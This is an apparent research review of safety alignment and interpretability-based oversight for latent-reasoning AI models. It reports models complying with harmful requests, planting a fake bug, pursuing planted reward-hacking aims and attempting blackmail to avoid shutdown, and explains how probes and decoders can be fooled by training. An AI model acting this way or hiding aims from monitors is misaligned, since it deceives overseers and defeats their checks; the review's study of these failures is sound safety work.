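*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven reasoning models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, yet gave harmful help in roughly 70% to 90% of cases. One reasoned that a sexist email would be unethical and then wrote it anyway, because the user had asked for it.

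In models with stronger safety training, whether the model refuses may be largely decided before the reasoning begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the chain of thought. Across four open-weight models, the probe was 76% to 88% accurate at predicting whether the final answer would be a refusal, compared with 50% for guessing. The first token itself was almost no help in predicting refusals.

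They also cut each chain of thought short, sampled eight answers from that point and measured how much the answers disagreed:

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The measure is zero if all eight answers agree and 0.44 if seven of them do, and eight coin flips would average 0.875. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. Turning the reasoning off altogether left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model became better both at refusing harmful requests and at accepting harmless ones when it was allowed to reason.

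These results are compatible with the late collapse, because Yin and colleagues saw little or no collapse in the Phi and Qwen3 families, and two of the four models came from those families. The results are mildly reassuring about latent reasoning. If a hidden state computed before any reasoning mostly determines whether a model refuses, then moving the reasoning into vectors does little to weaken refusals. But the results also mean that current models make poor use of their written reasoning when deciding whether to refuse, and several research groups have tried to change that.

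### Training models to reason about safety in writing

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall its safety policy in its chain of thought, is one way to do this. A simpler method comes from In and colleagues, who attribute the weak refusals to a habit from mathematics and programming, where a model restates the problem and immediately starts solving it. In their training examples, the model first writes a sentence between these two steps judging whether the request is harmful and explaining why. If the request is harmful, the reasoning stops there.

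Training an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a thousand examples cut its rate of harmful answers from 83.5% to 4.8%, with little effect on its mathematics and programming. When In and colleagues removed the assessment sentence from the examples, the rate was 15.6%. The training also made the model refuse 14% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 0.4%, but tripling the number of examples brought this down to 2.4%.

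A single sentence may not be enough for a complicated request. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, describe safety reasoning as a chain of pairs,

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (x_T, y_T)

where each x is a concept in the request, such as making a bomb, and each y is a judgment about whether it is harmful. In their simplified model, a request is an average of one harmful concept c₀ and k harmless ones:

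x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) / (k + 1)

The harmful concept makes up half of a request that contains one harmless concept, and a tenth of a request that contains nine. Wei and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of safety judgments the model needs to refuse grows at least in proportion to k. The proof treats the earlier judgments as examples from which the model learns how to judge the whole request, which greatly simplifies what a language model does.

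They then measured how much of its reasoning a small Qwen3 model spent on safety, using harmful requests at three levels of complexity.

| Complexity | Average length of reasoning | Share about safety when it refused | Share about safety when it complied | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 tokens | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Medium | 712 tokens | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
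| High | 1,096 tokens | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

The pattern fits the theory, but causation could run the other way. A model that is already going to refuse will write more about safety, and Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is often predictable from the start.

The training results are better evidence. RAPO teaches a model to open its reasoning with a paragraph about safety. A judge model gives the paragraph 1 point if its depth suits the request, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it is irrelevant or incoherent. The judge also scores the answer, and the sum of the two scores is the reward for reinforcement learning. Training cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 62.3% to 7.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 70.9% to 15.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The larger model also complied with fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous,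 90.4% instead of 99.2%.

### What latent deliberation would lose

A judge cannot read continuous thoughts, so developers would have only the answer to score. In a test with the smaller Qwen3 model, Wei and colleagues found that scoring the answer alone left the success rate at 22.3%, compared with 15.8% when they also scored the reasoning. The loss from switching to continuous thoughts could be larger than this 6.5-point difference, because even the model scored only on its answers still reasoned in words.

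Reasoning in writing can also make an implied harmful request explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that models behaved safely 95% to 100% of the time when a harmful request appeared word for word in their input, even in a very long text. Safety fell sharply when the models had to piece the same request together from scattered fragments. If a model writes down what the fragments add up to, its ordinary refusal training can apply to the full request. A model that reasons outside natural language might never write the request down. But some of the tested models reasoned in writing, so being able to write the request down did not reliably protect them.

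To refuse, a model also has to keep track of what the user asked. Unlike Huginn, Ouro reads the prompt only once and carries it in a state that the loop keeps changing. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise four times the size of the starting state, every model that reads the prompt only once produced broken or unrelated text. But across all the looped models they tested, noise turned at most 4% of the answers to safety prompts into harmful help.

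In and colleagues do not explain how their method could work with continuous thoughts. Their harm assessment is a written sentence, so a latent version would need another way to ensure that the assessment happens and affects the answer.

### Moving safety reasoning into vectors

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the Security-Auditability Dilemma with Auditable Latent Chain-of-Thought Alignment*, offer one such way, though they were mainly concerned with attackers. In their tests, attackers who could read a model's safety reasoning and revise their requests succeeded 76.3% of the time, compared with 25.9% when the reasoning was hidden. Even when the reasoning text is hidden, the model can copy from it into its answer. In one case, a model worked through a dangerous procedure, concluded that it had to refuse, and then repeated part of the procedure in its refusal.

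Their method, ALCA, keeps most of the chain of thought in words. After each step, a probe estimates from the hidden state whether the next step will be about safety. If the probability is above 0.5, the model takes that step in six continuous thoughts, z₁ to z₆, and then goes back to writing. The training loss has three parts:

loss = ‖z₆ − z*‖² − λ Σ log P(later text | z) − β log P(written step | z, key)

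Here z* is the hidden state of a teacher model after it reads the same step in words, so the first part trains the last thought to be close to the state that written reasoning would have produced. The second part trains the model to continue correctly after the thoughts. The third trains it to turn the thoughts back into text when it receives a key, a learned vector that a user cannot type. The weights λ and β balance the parts.

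Averaged over four attack methods and three models, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Written safety reasoning, visible to the attacker | 21.7% |
| Written safety reasoning, hidden from the attacker | 15.7% |
| ALCA, with its thoughts decoded and shown | 29.2% |
| ALCA | 9.0% |

Companies can already hide a chain of thought from users, so latent reasoning should be compared with hidden written reasoning. Attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time against hidden written reasoning and 9.0% of the time against latent reasoning. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time with one latent thought and 9.1% with six. This suggests that the content of ALCA's thoughts affects its behavior, whereas Zhang and colleagues could swap the thoughts they studied between questions without affecting accuracy. But more thoughts also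 give a model more computation regardless of their content, which could also explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an overseer could audit the model's thoughts by decoding them into text and comparing that text with safety reasoning the model was made to write out for the same request. The average similarity in meaning was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The thoughts therefore seem to contain enough to reproduce the usual reasoning, but they could also contain other content. Safety reasoning is also formulaic, so passages about two unrelated requests might already score fairly high. Comparing the decoded thoughts for one request with the written reasoning for another would give a baseline.

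Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a decoded explanation can differ from what caused the answer. In one experiment, they trained a version of ALCA without the loss on later text. Partway through training, the decoded reasoning stopped matching the written reasoning, but the model kept resisting attacks, so tracking only the success of attacks would not have revealed that the audit had failed.

### Rewarding safe hidden states

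Another approach leaves the reasoning in words and trains the hidden states behind it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, wanted to fix models that refuse in the answer after reasoning in a harmful way. Their method, CRAFT, takes the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning and converts it to a shorter vector z. They first train these vectors to form three groups, for safe reasoning, unsafe reasoning and reasoning that needs another look. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for a safe answer and for a z close to the safe group, and adds a reward for consistency:

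R = 1 − |p_z − p_y|

where p_z is the probability of safety that a small classifier reads from z, and p_y is the probability that a separate evaluator gives to the answer. If the answer looks 95% safe but the hidden state looks only 30% safe, the model earns 0.35 instead of the full point.

On a set of 100 harmful requests, CRAFT reduced the share of harmful content in the reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.687 to 0.165, and the harmfulness score of its answers from 0.370 to 0.056. The rewards that used hidden states contributed more than the one that used the answer. Averaged over the reasoning and the answers on two sets of requests, harmfulness was 0.099 with all the rewards. It rose to 0.279 without the answer reward, 0.353 without the reward for being near the safe group, and 0.371 without the consistency reward.

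Luo and colleagues also prove that training cannot settle on a model whose answers look safe while its hidden states look clearly unsafe. The proof assumes that the model can always change its hidden state slightly without changing its answer. If so, it can earn more reward by making the hidden state look safer to the classifier. But the same freedom makes latent reasoning hard to supervise, because the model could earn that reward by changing only what the classifier reads and leaving the computation that matters the same.

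The experiments partly address that worry, because GPT-4o judged the written reasoning separately and found it much less harmful. That check wouldn't be possible with a model that reasoned in continuous thoughts, and it is imperfect even for written reasoning, as Google's accidental penalty showed.

### What filters can see

A text filter checks the request and the answer, so it can't detect whether a model's aim is good or bad if the model would give the same answer either way. Ramjee's model, for example, had learned immoral reasoning, but its actions showed almost no sign of it.

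The filter itself can also reason without words. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, built CoLaGuard by training a Llama model on about 127,000 labeled examples with written explanations. They then replaced the explanations with six latent steps in stages. Each step takes as its input a mixture of the previous hidden state h and the average embedding of the likely next tokens:

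input = g(α h + (1 − α) Σ_v p(v) e(v))

where p(v) is the probability of token v, e(v) is its embedding, and g is a small trained network. With α at 0.6, the mixture keeps each step closer to the words the model might have written.

The scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A filter that catches 80% of harmful items, and whose alarms are correct 90% of the time, scores 84.7.

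| Filter | F1 | Time per query | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, no reasoning | 75.6 | 0.11 seconds | 3.7 |
| GuardReasoner, written reasoning | 83.8 | 4.41 seconds | 289.4 |
| CoLaGuard, latent reasoning | 83.8 | 0.34 seconds | 12.9 |

This somewhat supports the idea that a model can still judge harm when it reasons in vectors, at least over six steps and with many labeled examples. But most of that ability did not depend on the latent steps, since CoLaGuard still scored 80.9 without them. Sai and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to it, and they warn that gaps inherited from the explanations it was trained on may be harder to notice now that it no longer writes explanations. CoLaGuard reasons in vectors but reads only text, so it cannot detect a harmful aim behind a harmless answer either.

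A filter that reads the model's hidden states could in principle tell such cases apart, and it could act earlier. The probe by Ri and colleagues often predicted that a model would comply before the model had written any reasoning. But a probe that is accurate on a balanced test set can still raise mostly false alarms in daily use if harmful requests are rare. ALCA's probe caught 99% of the harmful prompts in a balanced set, and 98% of its alarms were correct, so it also flagged about 2% of the harmless prompts. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were harmful, a filter with these error rates would catch 99 of them and flag about 2,000 harmless ones. In ALCA, a false alarm only moves a step into vectors, but a filter that blocked answers would inconvenience many people.

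Filters of this kind also depend on how a particular model encodes its thoughts. Ouro's refusal direction changes with the number of loops, as its harmfulness does, so a probe trained at one loop count may fail at another. Representational drift during training could also make a probe fail. A text filter avoids this problem because a model's answers have to stay in human language for people to use them.

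The easiest examples to collect for training a probe are harmful and harmless requests. A probe trained on them will detect that a request is harmful, but it may not detect that a model is pursuing a harmful aim of its own while working on a harmless task.

### Whether these safeguards are only patches

One criticism of refusals and filters is that they block certain outputs without changing the model's values. Much of the evidence on refusal supports this. Removing a single direction from a small Ouro model eliminated most of its refusals, and training on 700 examples restored most of the refusals in the DeepSeek models. That refusals are so easy to remove or restore suggests that they don't reflect settled values, though it doesn't prove this, because a complicated judgment could also act through a single direction. But some models recognized harm and helped anyway, so refusal depends on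 more than recognizing harm.

The argument for relying on safety filters is that a model can affect the world only through its outputs. If a filter caught every harmful answer and action, it would not matter what the model valued or whether it reasoned in words. The argument is strong when anyone can recognize the harm from the output itself, as with instructions for making a weapon, and in those cases it applies equally to models that reason outside natural language.

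Refusals and safety filters work less well when no single output looks harmful. In and colleagues tested attacks that start with an innocent question and escalate over several turns. These succeeded 52.5% of the time against the original DeepSeek models and 15% of the time after the new training. An agent's actions can be harder to judge than a conversation, because deleting a file may be routine maintenance or sabotage. A model that deliberately does poor work may produce nothing that a filter would recognize as harmful. Judging these cases requires knowing something about what the model was trying to do, and in a model that reasons without words, the most direct evidence of that is in its hidden states.

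## How the alignment of latent reasoning could be checked

Overseers who want to use a model's hidden states as evidence about its aims need a way to read those states and a way to check the reading. Most tools for this come from research on ordinary language models. Researchers have used them to recover arithmetic from small latent reasoners and to find misaligned aims that other researchers had planted in ordinary models. It is much less clear that these tools would find an aim that arose on its own in a model that reasons at length without words.

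### Projecting thoughts onto the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection, the method that requires the least computation, applies the output matrix W to a continuous thought and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used it on Coconut's crossword and sudoku problem and measured how often it works. They decoded only grade-school mathematics and left out two sets of logic puzzles, on which Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answers without latent steps.

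For each mathematics problem, a search program worked backward from the answer through a known solution, looking for each step's numbers among the ten top-ranked tokens of earlier thoughts. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found a complete solution for 65% of the problems the model got right, and for 93% when it could also use numbers from the question. For a larger Coconut model and two CODI models, the rate was 65% to 71% with the question's numbers but only 8% to 17% without them, because these models mostly stored the result of each step and not the numbers that went into it. When the program looked for solutions taken from unrelated problems, it found them only 2% to 8% of the time, even with the question's numbers.

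This search only works if the overseer already knows a correct solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second procedure that doesn't need one. It takes the top-ranked whole number in a thought, finds a calculation that could have produced it, and changes a number in the question to see whether the thought changes to match. For example, if the three crosswords took twelve minutes each instead of ten, the 30 should become 36. The procedure tries three edits for every step. On 460 suitable problems, it confirmed a full chain of steps for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when only one edit per step had to work, and for 67% when all three had to.

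The share it could confirm was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a chain that cannot be confirmed may be a warning that the answer is wrong. This is a drawback for alignment, because overseers most need to read a model's reasoning when the model does something unexpected.

The method may also work because Coconut and CODI were both trained on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that it may fail on models with a weaker tie to language. There are already signs of this. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to a Llama model with about a billion parameters cut the share of confirmed chains by up to 49 percentage points. *INTACT* (2026) trains a small network to reproduce the effect of early written steps on a frozen language model, and the resulting vectors cannot be read directly as the steps they replace.

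### The Jacobian lens

Vocabulary projection assumes that every layer encodes concepts in the same way as the top one. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that corrects for the differences. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer l they compute a matrix

J_l = average of ∂h_top / ∂h_l

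over a thousand prompts. It records how a small change to the hidden state at layer l usually changes the state at the top of the stack, at the same position in the text or a later one. The reading is then

softmax(W norm(J_l h_l))

where norm rescales the vector. The top-ranked words are the ones that this state would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. If J_l changed nothing, the formula would be ordinary vocabulary projection.

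Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to ordinary Claude models, whose wordless reasoning takes place within a forward pass. When a model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. More troubling readings came from one of Anthropic's audits, in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant a fake one. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception.

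The researchers also tried the lens on two models that others had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens's readings at the start of the response included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which almost never appeared for a comparison model. The second had a hidden objective of exploiting supposed biases in reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for the comparison model, or when vocabulary projection was used instead of the lens.

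These are the best results so far for reading a planted aim directly from hidden states, but the researchers knew what had been planted, so they knew which words to look for. Most of the second model's other top words were unremarkable, such as "assistant" and "bot", and someone without that knowledge might have missed the two that mattered. The cheating model's readings also contained words like "fake" after it was trained on synthetic documents about cheating but before reinforcement learning trained it to cheat. The lens may therefore partly detect the subjects a model was trained on, and not only what it is about to do.

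Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested the method on the looped models Ouro and Huginn. The standard lens, which relates each layer to the model's final state, showed only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops. Fitting a separate lens to the end of each loop revealed the missing content. On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", for example, "Italy" was readable from the second loop onward. At the end of each loop, Ouro converts its conclusions into a form close to tokens, which the next loop encodes again, so a lens cannot follow a concept from one loop into the next. In Huginn, each lens worked only for the last one or two loops before the point it was fitted to.

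An overseer with the wrong lens would therefore have seen nothing suspicious in Ouro, and could easily have concluded that there was nothing to find. However, monitoring a long computation does not necessarily require a separate lens for each loop. Lenses fitted at different loops of Huginn were almost identical, so the same lens can be used for all of them.

Wang and Reid studied loops, not continuous thoughts like Coconut's. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens's readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way up the stack, and above that they show only the model's next output. Coconut's thoughts come from the top of the stack, so an overseer might learn more from the layers that compute a thought than from the finished thought.

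### Models that describe hidden states

A list of single words doesn't show how the concepts are related. A reader can easily guess the connection between "spider", "legs" and "eight", but "user", "harm" and "prevent" could describe a model that is trying to prevent harm or one that is trying to prevent the user from noticing it. Activation oracles give fuller answers. They are language models that take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that oracles trained on a varied set of tasks matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests.

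An oracle can also produce a fluent answer that has little to do with the hidden state, because it is a language model with knowledge of its own. Its training may make this worse. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with two of the three parts of the standard training recipe: the conversations about hidden states, and the task of predicting the text before or after a hidden state. Its proposed improvements include better conversations and showing the oracle hidden states from several layers and positions at once.

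Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a way to check text descriptions of a model's hidden states. One model describes a hidden state in text, and a second tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the rebuilt vector close to the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test but did not write this in its output. The researchers confirmed the findings with other methods.

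A description could allow the second model to rebuild 90% of a vector and still leave out the part that drives the behavior. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the part of a concept's vector that the J-lens could read made up only 6% or 7% of its variance, yet it carried nearly all of the concept's effect on what the model reported. The training also doesn't require each statement in the description to be true.

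### Probes and the shortage of real examples

A probe checks for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To train one, researchers collect hidden states with and without that property, fit weights that separate the two groups, and test the result on states they held back. Running the trained probe takes very little compute.

*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLR, a small reader that evaluates each possible answer together with the hidden state, and compares it with several probes. All of them read the latent thoughts of a CODI model built on GPT-2. One task was to pick the model's final answer from four options, and the other was to decide whether a number appeared in the reference solution.

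| Reader | Final answer (guessing: 25%) | Number in solution (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state blanked out | 35.9% | 49.8% |
| Linear probe | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Attention probe | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| CLR | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| Language model with 1.7 billion parameters | 76.8% | 76.3% |

In the first row, which is a control, a reader that saw none of the model's thoughts still picked the right answer 36% of the time, because the options themselves gave clues. The linear probe failed on the second task because a linear score adds up separate contributions from the thought and from the number, so it has no good way to tell whether the two match. Someone relying on a weaker probe might have concluded that the information was absent when it was only in a form the probe could not use.

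In these tasks, a computer can label every example from the model's answer. Deception has no such automatic label, real incidents are rare, and a model that is hiding its aims will not report them, so researchers plant misalignment or instruct models to act it out. A probe trained on those examples may learn whatever is peculiar to them, as Ramjee's probe may have learned to detect a trigger token. Even a good score on other planted examples would not show that the probe can detect an aim that developed during ordinary training.

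False alarms are easier to control, because ordinary behavior is plentiful. CLR's creators applied it to messages that one model passes to another as vectors, checking whether each message agreed with the sender's public statement. They scored a set of honest messages for agreement and set the alarm threshold at the one in position

⌊α(n + 1)⌋

counting up from the lowest score, where n is the number of honest messages, α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding down. With 199 messages and a rate of 5%, that is the tenth lowest score. At this nominal rate, the system caught 93.1% of the messages that the researchers had swapped for others.

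The guarantee on false alarms holds only if future honest messages resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so drift in the model's encoding could break it. The guarantee also does not limit how many dishonest messages the auditor misses. CLR checks a compressed version of each message, and the compression removes some changes. The auditor could not detect a sender that made only changes of that kind, however well the threshold was set.

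### Changing a thought to see what it does

A correct reading of a latent thought can still be irrelevant if the model doesn't use the information. To test whether it does, researchers change the thought and check whether the answer changes as the reading predicts.

Gurnee and colleagues did this by swapping two concepts inside a hidden state. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else. After a swap of "spider" and "ant", the model said that the animal that spins webs has six legs. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

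The same test can show that a model represents a concept without using it for a particular task. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, so the researchers could not have told from the lens alone which behavior depended on the concept.

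Latent reasoners have done less well on such tests. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes an experiment on pairs of mathematics questions that differ by an edit. For each question, the researchers gave the model the thought it had produced for the other question in the pair. In about 40% of pairs, the decoded thought contained a value from the other question, but the model did not give that question's answer. Most often, the thought went wrong after that value and the model arrived at neither answer. This is a less serious failure than ignoring the thought, but it means that a reading can be correct about what a thought contains and still not predict what the model will do.

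A failed test is also hard to interpret. In Ouro, Wang and Reid had to keep an edit in place through every remaining loop, because each new loop tended to restore the original content. In one experiment, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did. An overseer who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the concept. Jin and colleagues found that responsiveness to edits can fall while accuracy rises, so developers would need to repeat these tests as training continues.

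### Searching for a hidden objective

Behavioral audits work on any model that acts, whether or not anyone can read its vectors. The most informative audits are blind, meaning that one group plants an objective in a model and another has to find it. The chocolate-adding model comes from a blind audit that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The three teams that found the hidden objective had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could only converse with the model. This suggests that behavior alone may not be enough, although a single failure is weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later automated a similar exercise, and AI agents that could read natural-language descriptions of a misaligned model's hidden states did better than agents without them. Some succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

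An audit can easily miss misalignment by testing a model in the wrong setting. After safety training, the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks seemed aligned in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes the test. Gurnee and colleagues examined a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from its hidden states, it stated this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It refused in the other 167, often on ethical grounds, so most of its good behavior did not depend on recognizing the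 test.

This combination of methods seems especially promising for latent reasoners. An overseer could try to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested and run the test again, even though a transcript would not reveal that suspicion. The overseer would first have to find the directions that represent the suspicion, and an intervention on this scale may also change the model in other ways.

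### Keeping thoughts readable by design

Developers could also make thoughts easier to decode by adding a training term that ties them to written steps, as Chen and colleagues did with a decoder. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead matches GPT-2's thoughts to representations of written reasoning. In its examples, vocabulary projection then shows the expected intermediate values, such as 80 and 160 in a problem about sheep, but individual examples do not show how often this happens. In the flow-matching experiments, which used a decoder, all intermediate values appeared in the right order for 46% to 49% of questions, compared with 39% for CODI and 19% for Coconut.

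*CALR* (2026) explains why such a term may not be enough. In simplified form, these methods minimize

−log p(y | x, z) + λ L_text(z, c)

where x is the question, z the thoughts, c the written solution and y the answer. The second term makes the thoughts match the solution, but the first still lets the model answer from the question alone. Both can then be low while the readable thoughts have no influence on the answer. Hiding the question when the model answers would force it to use the thoughts, though not necessarily the part of them that the decoder reads.

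Periodic written checkpoints offer a stronger guarantee. Suppose a model writes a summary after every ten thoughts, and the software then deletes the thoughts and all other vectors computed so far. The model can carry forward only what it wrote in the summary, so even in a chain of a thousand thoughts, the longest unreadable stretch would be ten thoughts. The model could still hide a message in the wording of the summary, but it would have far less room. It would also lose much of the bandwidth that makes latent reasoning attractive.

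Ouro has a weak version of this, because its training requires the state at the end of each loop to predict the next token. Wang and Reid found that the top-ranked token after the third loop matched the final output 92% of the time. But Ouro passes on the whole vector, not just the token, so the vector can also carry other information.

### Whether misaligned reasoning uses concepts people can name

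Translating a model's thoughts into words is a reliable check only if the important thoughts can be put into words. The evidence partly supports the idea that they can. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of the unspoken middle step in each of 90 questions and split it into the part the J-lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they also stopped the rest from influencing the readable part, the 28% fell to 6%.

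They also tested the link between words and behavior by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and other principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model became more honest even in tasks where nobody interrupted it. On a test of whether it would admit to having invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. In this model, at least, much of the improvement depended on concepts that it could put into words.

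This may not hold for all misaligned reasoning. The readable part of the hidden states accounted for at most 10% of their variance. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes this part as a specific set of representations within a model's internal activity that are positioned to influence verbal report, so readings based on language may be incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practiced misaligned habit might bypass the readable part, just as continuing a passage in Spanish did. They tested models that learned to think and act in human language, and a model trained for a long time to reason in vectors might rely much less on nameable concepts.

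The words a lens shows can also be misleading. If a model valued Carlsmith's "schmonesty" instead of honesty, a lens limited to the existing vocabulary would probably show "honest", since it has no closer word. Similarly, searching for words like "fraud" and "secretly" may reveal a model that represents its own behavior as wrongdoing, but might miss one that represents the same behavior as efficient or helpful. Causal and behavioral tests are less exposed to this problem because they can show that a thought leads to harm even if nobody can name the thought.

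### Why training on a check can ruin it

Once a probe detects deceptive thoughts, it is tempting to train the model until the probe stops firing. Suppose the probe gives a thought z the probability p = σ(w · z + b) of being deceptive, and developers add the penalty λp to the loss. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the thought is

λ p(1 − p) w

which points only along w, the direction the probe reads. Take w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a thought (3, 3) that holds a deceptive plan in both numbers. The probe gives it a probability of 0.95. Training can lower this to 0.05 by changing the thought to (−3, 3), and if later layers read the plan from the second number, the model will still carry it out. Training might instead remove the plan, but the probe's score would look the same in both cases. If deception also helps the model earn its reward, training has a reason to keep the plan and hide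 it.

Decoders have the same weakness. A model rewarded when its decoded thoughts look safe can learn to produce thoughts that look safe when decoded. ALCA showed that decoded explanations can stop matching a model's reasoning while the model's behavior stays the same. The lens can also mislead, even though nobody trains it. After Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write about its principles, words like "honest" and "ethical" became more common in the lens's readings of the model. Only the removal experiment showed that they affected the model's behavior, and on a second test of deception, removing them undid only part of the improvement.

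Developers can keep some probes and decoders out of training and use them only for checking. This helps, but less so if developers act on the results too often. A company that retrains its model whenever a reserved probe flags a problem, and keeps the first version that passes, is selecting for models whose problems the probe cannot detect.

| Method | Evidence so far | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
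| Vocabulary projection | Recovered solutions for 65% to 93% of correct arithmetic answers in small models | Weaker on wrong answers and on models less tied to text |
| J-lens | Showed words related to planted aims in two ordinary models | Reads single words, and can miss content in looped models |
| Oracles and autoencoders | Revealed unspoken suspicion of tests in Claude Opus 4.6 | Fluent descriptions may be wrong or incomplete |
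| Probes | Predicted a CODI model's answers well above chance | Few labeled examples of real misalignment |
| Causal tests | Exchanging a concept changed 54% to 70% of answers as predicted | A failed edit may only mean that the edit was too small |
| Behavioral audits | Three of four teams found a planted objective | The model may recognize the test |
| Readable designs | Showed all intermediate values in order for up to 49% of questions | The answer may not depend on the readable part |
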